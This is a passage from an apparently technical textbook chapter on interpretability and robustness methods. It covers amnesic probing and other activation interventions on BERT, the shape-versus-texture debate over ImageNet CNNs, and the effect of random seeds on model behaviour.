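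A direction in the activations can also affect the output strongly while carrying little information that a probe can use. The 2026 paper *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports such a case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. The direction with the strongest effect on the output was only 54% accurate at identifying which of two tasks the model was doing, while random directions averaged 82.5%.

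### Removing a property

To test whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove it from the activations and measure how the output changes. For a property with two values, the method works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations h. Its weights form a vector w, which gives a direction in the space of activations.
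2. Remove that direction by projection: h′ = Ph, where P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw) and I is the identity matrix. Now w·h′ = 0 for every input, so this probe can no longer tell the two values apart.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Pass the final activations to the rest of the model and compare its output with the original output.

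Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, which in effect classifies each position in a text by the word that belongs there. They removed six grammatical properties from its last layer, one at a time. Because any damage to the activations might reduce accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives the results for text in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

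| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Accuracy of guessing the most common value | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | BERT's accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
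| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected the starts and ends of phrases well, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the last layer. Across the six properties, they found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance to BERT. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation in general, but the phrase boundary result shows that a probe can easily detect a property that has little effect on the output.

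Removing grammatical relations from BERT's 768-dimensional activations lowered its accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by about 82. The 87-point loss is therefore much weaker evidence that BERT used grammatical relations than it first appears. When BERT had to predict hidden words, its accuracy was 4.67% after either removal, so that test gave no evidence that BERT used them.

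A second control tests whether the procedure removed anything besides the intended property. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the property's correct value again and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for five properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, where the procedure had evidently removed other useful information.

### How removal can damage a correlated property

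The method depends on the probe finding a direction that represents only the intended property. To see what happens when it doesn't, suppose a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and a layer has two activations, (a, b). Activation a is positive when the sentences contradict each other, and b is positive when the second sentence contains a negation. The classifier predicts "contradicts" whenever a is positive and ignores b. In 90% of the examples, contradiction and negation are either both present or both absent.

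Since the sign of b always indicates whether there is a negation, a probe with weights (0, 1) would be perfect. But with the activations in the table below, maximum-margin training prefers the weights (½, ½), which have a norm of 0.71 instead of 1, so the probe uses a as well as b. Projecting out its direction gives

P(a, b) = ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

| Share of examples | Contradiction | Negation | Activations before | Activations after |
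|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Yes | Yes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 45% | No | No | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 5% | No | Yes | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| 5% | Yes | No | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

For 90% of the examples, the classifier now has no information and performs at chance, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 55%. An analyst would conclude that the classifier relied heavily on negation, although it never used negation. A probe can still detect negation in the other 10%, so the procedure would continue, and the next projection would erase what remains.

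The two controls may not catch this mistake. If a and b were two of several hundred activations, removing two random directions would hardly affect the classifier. Giving the classifier the correct value for negation and retraining its final step would restore accuracy to 90%, because negation predicts the label that often. An analyst could easily think this recovery confirmed that the lost information was mainly about negation.

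Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen under general conditions. Even when a concept's own features are enough for a perfect probe, the probe will use a correlated feature if doing so widens the margin for the hardest examples. In their experiments with text classifiers, stronger correlations caused the projection meant to remove the concept to remove more information about the main task, until the classifier could only guess. Removing the concept from a classifier that did not use it made the classifier either less accurate or dependent on the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also reports that accurate linear probes often rely heavily on features that only correlate with the concept.

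### Changing a property instead of removing it

A counterfactual intervention gives the property another value, for instance by changing the activations for a singular subject into those for a plural one. A linear method called AlterRep uses the same probes as the removal procedure. With one probe, whose direction w has length 1, it computes

h′ = Ph + α·s·|w·h|·w,

where s is +1 or −1 depending on the desired value and α sets the strength of the change. Other methods train a nonlinear probe and adjust the activations until it predicts the new value, while limiting how far any activation can move.

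These methods can also change properties correlated with the one they target. In the contradiction example, using AlterRep with α = 1 to remove a negation turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1). The new activations look normal, but a has changed along with b, so the classifier switches its prediction even though it ignores negation.

### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well six methods change one property while leaving another alone. They studied BERT's choice of verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the correct verb depends on whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. The interventions changed or removed the subject's grammatical number, and should have left the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys", unchanged.

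To measure the results, Canby and colleagues trained separate "validation probes" on other sentences, chosen so that the two properties were independent. They used these probes to calculate two scores from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's predicted probabilities and the intended ones. For a counterfactual intervention on a property with two values, it equals the probability of the new value. For removal, the intended probabilities are 50:50 and the distance counts double, so a prediction of 80:20 has a completeness of 0.4.
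- Selectivity measures how little the predictions for the other property change. If the intervention changes them from 90:10 to 60:40, the change is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, and selectivity is 0.67.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either is low. The table gives the scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
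|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP (used in amnesic probing) | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger interventions generally had higher completeness but lower selectivity, and no method achieved both high completeness and high selectivity. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1–9 and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10–12, while the removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

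Canby and colleagues conclude that the most serious criticisms of causal probing apply mainly to removal. This conclusion may partly result from how they measured completeness. Every subject in the sentences is either singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on activations without a number, and their predictions for such activations may mean little. About 70% of the subjects are singular, and a probe that always gave "singular" a probability of 0.7 would give removal a completeness of only 0.6, even if no information about number remained.

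The interventions' effects on BERT's choice of verb support the completeness scores more than the selectivity scores. At most settings, AlterRep reduced accuracy from 98.6% almost to zero, as it should if BERT uses the subject's number and the intervention reverses it. But the nonlinear methods reduced accuracy just as much at strong settings where their selectivity was very low, so a large effect on the output does not show that an intervention changed only the intended property. The study covers only one model and one task with two properties, and results could be worse for classifiers whose features are more strongly correlated.

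### Interchange interventions

Another way to change activations is to copy them from a different input. These interchange interventions can test a hypothesis about the steps by which a network reaches its answer. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the result somewhere and then adds the third. For the input (1, 3, 5), the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. For (4, 5, 6), the intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15. If some group of activations stores the intermediate sum, copying those activations from the second run into the first should change the first run's output to 9 + 5 = 14.

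If such swaps always have the predicted effect for every step of the hypothesised algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

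Geiger and colleagues used this method to study classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences had complicated combinations of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A BERT classifier was 88.5% accurate on the test set, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older type of network. The researchers hypothesized that the classifiers first work out how corresponding phrases are related, then combine these relations into an answer. For each location they tested, they made swaps between all pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect.

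For almost every type of phrase, they found a substantial set for BERT and a much smaller one for the LSTM. BERT therefore follows the hypothesised steps for some examples, but the result doesn't show how it handles the others. The swaps were also much more selective than probes. For object phrases such as "no bread", probes could read the relation from nearly every location, whereas the swaps worked at only a few.

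Later versions of the method learn an invertible function, called an alignment map, which they apply to the activations before the swap and reverse afterwards. They therefore do not need to assume that each variable has its own group of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this function can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network can match any algorithm. Their proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input.

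Their experiments show that this is also a problem in practice. On a task that requires identifying who received something in a sentence, complex maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights. They also succeeded on small trained models that couldn't do the task. With linear maps, accuracy came close to 100% only for a fully trained model.

A good match is therefore evidence about the network only if the map is simple. Geiger and colleagues' study of BERT avoids the problem because it swaps activations directly. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps, but a linear map may miss variables that the network represents nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that, as of 2025, nobody had found such a variable in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found some in small networks.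 Canby and colleagues' results are still a reason for caution, because nonlinear interventions worked better than linear ones in most of BERT's layers.

### When a swap has no effect

Copying activations between images shows that the effect of an intervention on an image classifier depends on where and when it takes place. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles. This kind of network has a set of activations for each patch of the image and another for a "class token", from which it computes its answer. Huang and Chang made pairs of images by removing objects, then copied activations between the images in each pair.

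In 20 pairs of images, all with the same network, Huang and Chang found that the activations from which probes could predict the number of objects were often not the ones that affected the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes could not accurately predict the number from a patch that contained an object. Yet copying that patch's activations from an image with two objects into the network as it processed an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes predicted the number from such patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the patches' activations had no effect. For the class token, probes were about 90% accurate by the middle layers, but copying its activations changed the answer only in the last layers.

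Copying the class token in the middle layers may have no effect because later layers update it with information from the patches, which still reflect the original image. The lack of an effect shows only that changing this copy of the information is not enough to change the answer. The network may still use that information from elsewhere.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, found a similar problem with shortcuts. One of their datasets was Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background. They ran each classifier on an image and on a version without its original background, then replaced the activations at the background's location with those from the edited version. For each layer, they calculated

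(original score − score after the swap) / (original score − score for the edited image).

If removing the background from the image lowers a score by 4 and the swap lowers it by 3, the ratio is 0.75. The swaps removed much of the background's effect in early layers but little in later ones, where its influence had spread to other parts of the network. In 91% of the Waterbirds cases for a convolutional network and 93% for a vision transformer, the swaps stopped working partway through the network, typically about 60% of the way, and did not recover. Someone who tested only the later layers could wrongly conclude that the background didn't matter, even though Wang and Lu had chosen images for which removing it lowered the score.

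### Comparison with input edits

The main advantage of intervening on activations is that it does not always require a realistic counterfactual input. A probe needs only labelled examples, so researchers can study properties that are difficult to change in the input. For example, a word's part of speech is hard to change without changing the word or the rest of the sentence. Internal interventions can also show where in the network a property affects the output, which input edits alone cannot do.

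Internal interventions require access to the model's activations, which companies often don't give to outside auditors. These interventions avoid the problem of editing an input cleanly, but they require finding activations that represent only the intended property. Someone looking at an edited photograph can notice that the editor has added wrinkles, but nobody can inspect several hundred activations that way. The probes used to validate the activations may also respond to correlated properties.

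Internal interventions may also create activations that no real input produces. In the contradiction example, no pair of sentences gives (0, 0), so the classifier's response to it is weak evidence of how it treats real sentences. Interchange interventions reduce this problem by using activations from real inputs, but the combination may still be new to the network. After Huang and Chang's swaps, for example, a network processed a one-object image in which the object's patch carried information from a two-object image.

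Interchange interventions can also require edited inputs. If two photographs differ in their backgrounds, lighting and animals, swapping activations between them may change several features at once, so both image studies used pairs of images that differed in only one respect. With such pairs, running the model on both images shows more directly whether the feature affects the prediction, and swaps can then help locate the effect within the model.

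Input edits are also better for comparing models. The direction that represents fur colour in one network usually has no meaning in another, so researchers have to find a new direction for each network, and any difference in the results may come from the probes. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) makes this point about systems that detect unusual events in videos. Its input edits do not depend on any one detector, so researchers can use the same edits to compare separately trained detectors.

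## Testing image models by swapping or suppressing cues

Two ways of editing input images can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifiers. This happened in a dispute over whether convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by shape or by texture, meaning a repeated surface pattern such as fur or elephant skin. A 2018 paper and a 2025 paper have nearly the same title, but the later one adds the word "not". Both tested ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Researchers call shape, texture and colour "cues" because each can help identify an object.

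### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture from photographs by turning them into black silhouettes or line drawings. Networks recognised these much less often than people did. But the networks had learned only from natural images, so they may have done worse because these images were unfamiliar.

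The researchers therefore made more natural-looking images whose shape and texture came from different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories. For objects without a distinctive surface, such as bottles, the texture picture showed many of them side by side. They combined the pictures by style transfer, which alters an image until its layout resembles one picture and its fine patterns resemble another, as measured by a trained network's activations.

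They made five images for each pairing of categories, 1,280 in all, and left out of the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. A model's answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%. Another group still favoured shape even though the researchers had told them to name the texture and ignore the shape. Four networks had a much lower shape bias: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

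These networks date from 2012–2015, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the test to compare newer models. The architecture did not fix the preference. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings had a shape bias of 81%.

### What the ratio hides

The formula ignores every image for which the model's answer matched neither cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, so its shape bias is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. A model that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% has the same score, although it always names one of the cues and the first model names neither in 90% of images.

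The ratio can also rise when a model gets no better at recognising shapes. Suppose a network names the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 60%, which gives a shape bias of 0.25. If further training reduces the texture answers to 10% and leaves the shape answers at 20%, the shape bias rises to 0.67. The share of answers that match one of the two cues has fallen from 80% to 30%, but someone who saw only the ratio might think the network had learned to use shape.

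### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the images as well. The "texture" often includes colour and recognisable pieces of objects, such as parts of chairs. It also covers the background, whereas the shape occupies only part of the picture, and networks tend to favour features that cover more pixels. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

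A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the point about area. When they cut textures to fit the silhouettes of other objects and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture weakened. However, they found these images harder to interpret, because a silhouette filled with texture does not separate shape from texture as clearly.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories and edited them in four ways:

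- To suppress global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the nine pieces.
- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges.
- To suppress colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the edited pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP here is a vision transformer trained on images and their captions.

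| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

On these figures, the standard ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture, and a modern training recipe removed much of that dependence. Suppressing two cues at once gave a similar ranking. Networks adapted to ordinary photographs kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less with only texture and almost none with only colour.

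Part of the loss under shuffling comes from the sharp lines it creates where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines onto pictures whose pieces were still in place. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with real shuffling, so the lines produced about half the loss. The ResNet-50 with modern training kept 55% and 34%, so the lines produced about two thirds of its loss. The copied lines also interrupt some contours, so not all of their effect is an artefact. Still, 28% probably underestimates how well the standard network does without local shape.

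The scoring also made the networks look worse. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, while people just had to choose the right name. When the researchers accepted the network's most probable category, the standard ResNet-50's figure without local shape rose from 28% to 36%. It was still much lower than the figure without texture, which rose to 84%.

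A more basic difficulty is that "local shape" is ambiguous. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so a 6 × 6 grid has squares about 37 pixels wide. A square that size preserves the pattern of a dog's fur, but the grid may cut the dog's ear or muzzle into several pieces. Geirhos and colleagues had compared texture with the shape of whole objects, and the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when pictures were cut into nine pieces and scrambled. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Much of the dispute is about features of intermediate size, which could be called either small shapes or large textures.

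Kayyam (2026) defends the original claim on these grounds in *CNNs Don't See Shape*. The accompanying paper, *Position*, reports that standard convolutional networks follow texture over global shape when the two conflict, and attributes most evidence of shape bias to the networks' use of local fragments of objects. This is a reasonable reading of the shuffling results. Kayyam also argues that the architecture causes the problem and that more data or augmentation will not fix it. That is harder to reconcile with the ResNet-50 whose shape bias rose from 22% to 81% when only its training changed, unless the retrained network also relied on fragments.

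### Ordinary, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression test on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite images, using ResNet-50 throughout. The collections have different numbers of classes, so a network that guesses does better on some than on others. To correct for this, they calculated

(accuracy after the edit − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

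With ten classes, for example, chance is 10%. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the result is 40/80, or 0.5.

For ordinary photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, while smoothing or removing colour reduced it only slightly. Removing colour reduced accuracy substantially for most of the medical collections, which makes sense because doctors also use colour to judge skin and stained tissue. The exception was a set of chest X-rays that were already grey. Smoothing had a moderate effect on images of tissue and blood cells but little on those of retinas and skin. For satellite images, smoothing and removing colour each lowered accuracy substantially in all five collections. Many of their classes, such as fields and residential areas, are repeated patterns with no characteristic outline.

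Most of the networks for ordinary photographs had been pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks had started from random weights. When the satellite networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, removing texture or colour reduced their performance by up to 20% less, but the overall differences between the three kinds of image remained.

The results also depend on the choice of photographs. Over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after shuffling with the 6 × 6 grid. It therefore lost 38% of its accuracy after smoothing, compared with 20% in the test with 16 categories. One likely reason is that telling two breeds of dog apart takes finer detail than telling a dog from a truck. Another is that most photographs in the smaller test were ones a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Such photographs probably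 contain several strong cues, so losing one reduces accuracy less.

Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the 1,000 classes, but the network relied unusually little on local shape for zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls.

### Unrecognisable cues and a replacement test

Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each of the cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. In one image, the texture of an elephant hides the shape of a keyboard. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Unclear textures may explain part of people's very high shape bias, since nobody can choose a texture they don't recognise, but they do less to explain why networks preferred texture.

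A second criticism is that the cue-conflict test restricts the allowed answers. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, but the test considers only those that belong to its 16 categories. If a network's first choice for an image is "rabbit", which is not an allowed answer, and its second is "cat", the test counts the network as having recognised a cat. On average across convolutional networks, the restriction raised the share of answers that matched the shape from 4% to 20%, and the share that matched the texture from 21% to 30%. But ResNet-50's shape bias was similar in both cases, at just under 20% with all the classes and 22% with the restricted set. The restriction made ResNet-50's recognition look better but does not explain its apparent preference for texture.

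Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which presents each cue separately. It has 6,000 source images from 20 classes. Ten of the classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, have distinctive shapes, and the other ten, such as strawberries and cheetahs, have distinctive textures. For the shape classes, software isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws its contours in white on black. For the texture classes, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

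The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking of 1,000 classes. If the correct class has rank rᵢ for image i, and there are N images of a cue, then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ.

A correct first choice contributes 1, a correct second choice ½ and a correct hundredth choice 0.01. The shape preference is the sensitivity to shape divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, so Kim and colleagues report both sensitivities along with the ratio.

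ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture, so by this measure it has almost no preference. On the cue-conflict test, its preference for texture was more than three quarters. The older cue-conflict ratio can also be misleading when comparing networks. One ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training, which exposes a network to images with small changes chosen to make it misclassify them, had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22% for the ordinary version. But it was less sensitive than the ordinary version to both shape (0.43) and texture (0.50).

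To validate the new test, the researchers compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. They expected four groups of training methods to increase the preference for shape and adversarial training to have no effect on it. The new test's results matched all five expectations. The cue-conflict test showed no significant change for two of the four groups and a large change for adversarial training. The suppression test of Burgert and colleagues also failed to match the expectations. The new test's agreement with the expectations is weak support for it, because the expectations could be wrong.

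BagNet-9 provides a better check of the two tests. This network can process only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and cannot relate them to one another, so it should be almost unable to recognise a shape. Both tests gave the expected result. Its sensitivity was 0.05 to shape and 0.72 to texture, and its shape bias in the cue-conflict test was about 7%.

The new ratio also has a weakness, because it measures the two sensitivities on different classes. ResNet-50's scores compare how well it recognises a clock from its outline with how well it recognises a strawberry from its surface. A different selection of clocks, hourglasses and strawberries could change the ratio even if the network stayed the same. When the researchers used classes that had neither a distinctive shape nor a distinctive texture, the four groups of training methods no longer produced significant changes. White contours on black are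 also unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, which is the same problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer. Careful selection reduces the problem without removing it, since convolutional networks correctly classified an average of 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

### Making the suppressions equally strong

Comparing the effects of suppressing two cues is fair only if both are suppressed equally. If one edit removes nearly all the useful shape in a picture and another removes a little of the texture, accuracy will fall further with the first edit, even for a network that relies on both cues equally. By the measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their edits, a 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of an image's shape, while the bilateral filter left 52% of its texture. Even equal percentages would be weak evidence that the edits were equally strong, because the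 formulas for shape and texture are unrelated.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, show how misleading such measures can be. Moving a photograph sideways by five pixels greatly reduces its shape score, although the object is just as easy to recognise. They propose matching edits by how much they blur the distinctions between classes. Their procedure has four steps:

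1. Describe each image by handcrafted features. These are wavelet coefficients, which record how strongly the image varies at different scales and positions, for each colour channel in 21 regions.
2. Use the unedited images to find the combinations of these features that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Describe the edited images by the same combinations, without fitting them again.
4. Calculate J = S_B/S_W for the unedited and the edited images. S_B is the scatter between categories, the sum of squared distances from each category's average to the overall average, weighted by the number of images. S_W is the scatter within categories, the sum of squared distances from each image to its category's average.

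The Semantic Degradation Index is then

SDI = 1 − J_edited / J_unedited.

If J is 4 for the original photographs and 1 after blurring, the blur has an SDI of 0.75. To compare the blur fairly with a distortion that has an SDI of 0.25, the experimenter strengthens that distortion until its SDI is also 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur, which softens the whole image, and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly and so avoids the lines that shuffling creates. They applied each to images at many strengths and tested five convolutional networks: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4. At similar values of the index, all five lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. The researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

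Changing the edits produced most of this reversal, even before the matching. At one fixed setting of each edit, without matching, four of the five networks did worse under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. The exception was EfficientNet, which kept 75% under blur and 73% under distortion.

The new edits also preserve different things from the old ones. Blur softens edges as well as surfaces. At the fixed setting it left 79% of the image's shape by one measure and 57% by another, so some of the lost accuracy may come from weaker contours. Distortion bends an ear or a wheel but usually leaves it in one piece, whereas a 6 × 6 shuffle may cut it up. A network that recognises objects by such parts would do badly after shuffling and reasonably well after distortion. Distortion left only 22% and 2% of the shape by the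 same two measures, but both overstate the loss when pixels move.

One advantage of measuring an edit's strength with handcrafted features is that they don't depend on the networks being tested. If a network's own features defined the scale, an edit that happened to disturb that network would count as strong, and matching edits by strength would hide the reliance that the experiment is meant to measure.

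But the index does not strictly measure how much information about the class an edit destroys. Flipping every photograph left to right destroys none, yet it could raise the index, because the features depend on position and the combinations were fitted to unflipped images. Distortion also shifts parts of the image, so the index may overstate its damage. Matching would then pair a mild distortion with a harsh blur and make networks look more reliant on texture than they are. The opposite error is also possible, since the index may instead overstate the damage from blur, which removes the fine detail that many wavelet coefficients record.

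The researchers fitted the combinations to the same 800 images that they later edited, after reducing the features to as many as 512 dimensions. With so many dimensions and so few images, some of the measured separation between classes is probably accidental. An edit that disturbed only this accidental separation would raise the index without making any object harder to recognise. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but changing the measure does not test whether the features were a good choice.

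Human accuracy is another possible measure of an edit's strength, and the results of Burgert and colleagues allow a rough comparison. People kept 97.9% of their accuracy without texture and 96.5% without global shape, so the two edits were about equally hard for them. The standard ResNet-50 kept 79.5% and 83.2%, which suggests that it relies on both to a similar degree. Shuffling with the 6 × 6 grid was much harder for people too, so part of the network's large drop in accuracy reflects a stronger edit. This measure is also imperfect, because scores so close to 100% can hide differences in difficulty. And if people rely mostly on shape, removing texture will seem like a weak edit however much useful information it destroys.

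Jiang and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the edits, models, images and reference features they used. That restriction is necessary both for their conclusion and for the earlier finding that local shape matters most.

### Which question each test answers

The cue-conflict test measures which of two cues a network follows when they indicate different classes. Suppressing a cue measures how much the network's accuracy on ordinary images depends on it. A network can follow texture in every conflict and still lose more accuracy on ordinary images when shape is suppressed than when texture is.

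Suppose texture adds 2 to a network's score for the correct class, shape adds 1, and the network recognises the object if the total is above 0.5. When the cues disagree, the network always chooses the class that the texture indicates, so its shape bias is zero. But removing texture leaves a score of 1 and removing shape leaves a score of 2, so removing either cue alone doesn't lower the network's accuracy. Now suppose that 30% of the photographs are too blurred to show any texture. Removing shape then lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, while removing texture still has no effect.

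The two kinds of test also change images differently. Cue conflict replaces a cat's texture with an elephant's, while suppression removes most of the cat's texture. In the restaurant reviews described earlier, changing bad food to good likewise had a different effect from removing all mention of food. REFINED-BIAS instead measures whether a single cue is enough for recognition. A cue can be enough without being necessary, which is true of both cues in the example before the blurred photographs are added.

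| Test | What the researchers change | What the result measures | Result for the standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict (Geirhos and colleagues) | Give an object the texture of another class | Which cue wins | Texture, in 78% of the answers that matched either cue |
| Suppression (Burgert and colleagues) | Weaken one cue | How much accuracy depends on it | Kept 80% without texture, 83% without global shape and 28% without local shape |
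| Single cues (Kim and colleagues) | Show contours or patches of texture alone | Whether one cue is enough | Sensitivity of 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture |
| Matched suppression (Jiang and colleagues) | Blur or distort the image, with similar estimated damage to the classes | How much accuracy depends on a cue, after allowing for the strength of the edit | Kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion |

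For someone deploying a classifier, the most useful edit to test images is usually one that resembles the change they expect. If a satellite classifier will receive hazy images, blurring its test images is informative even if blurring doesn't isolate texture. Showing which cue the classifier relies on in general requires several edits of each cue, because a single edit may also damage other cues or leave visible traces that affect the output.

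## How architecture, training method and chance change the features used

All the tests described so far change a trained model's input or activations. Researchers can also intervene on the training run. In Penzel and Denzler's causal graph, the training data and training settings determine the model's weights, and the weights and the input together determine the prediction. An experimenter can therefore keep the data fixed and change the architecture, the starting weights or the training method, or keep all of those fixed and change one correlation in the data. Penzel and Denzler cite Karimi and colleagues (2023), who intervene on training settings to study how explanations relate to predictions.

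Some of the variation between training runs is pure chance. The random seed fixes choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Let R(a, d, s) be the reliance on some feature of a network with architecture a that was trained on data d with seed s. The effect of replacing architecture a₀ with a₁ is then

E[R(a₁, d, s)] − E[R(a₀, d, s)],

where both averages run over seeds. An experimenter who trains each architecture once has a single draw from each average, and the difference between two draws may come from the seeds alone.

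### Networks that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues measured the size of this chance variation. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same data and settings but different seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and trained 30 copies further on ImageNet, changing only the seed and the method of drawing random starting values. They tested all the copies on distorted versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

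| Test images | ResNet-50, average | Standard deviation | BiT, average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

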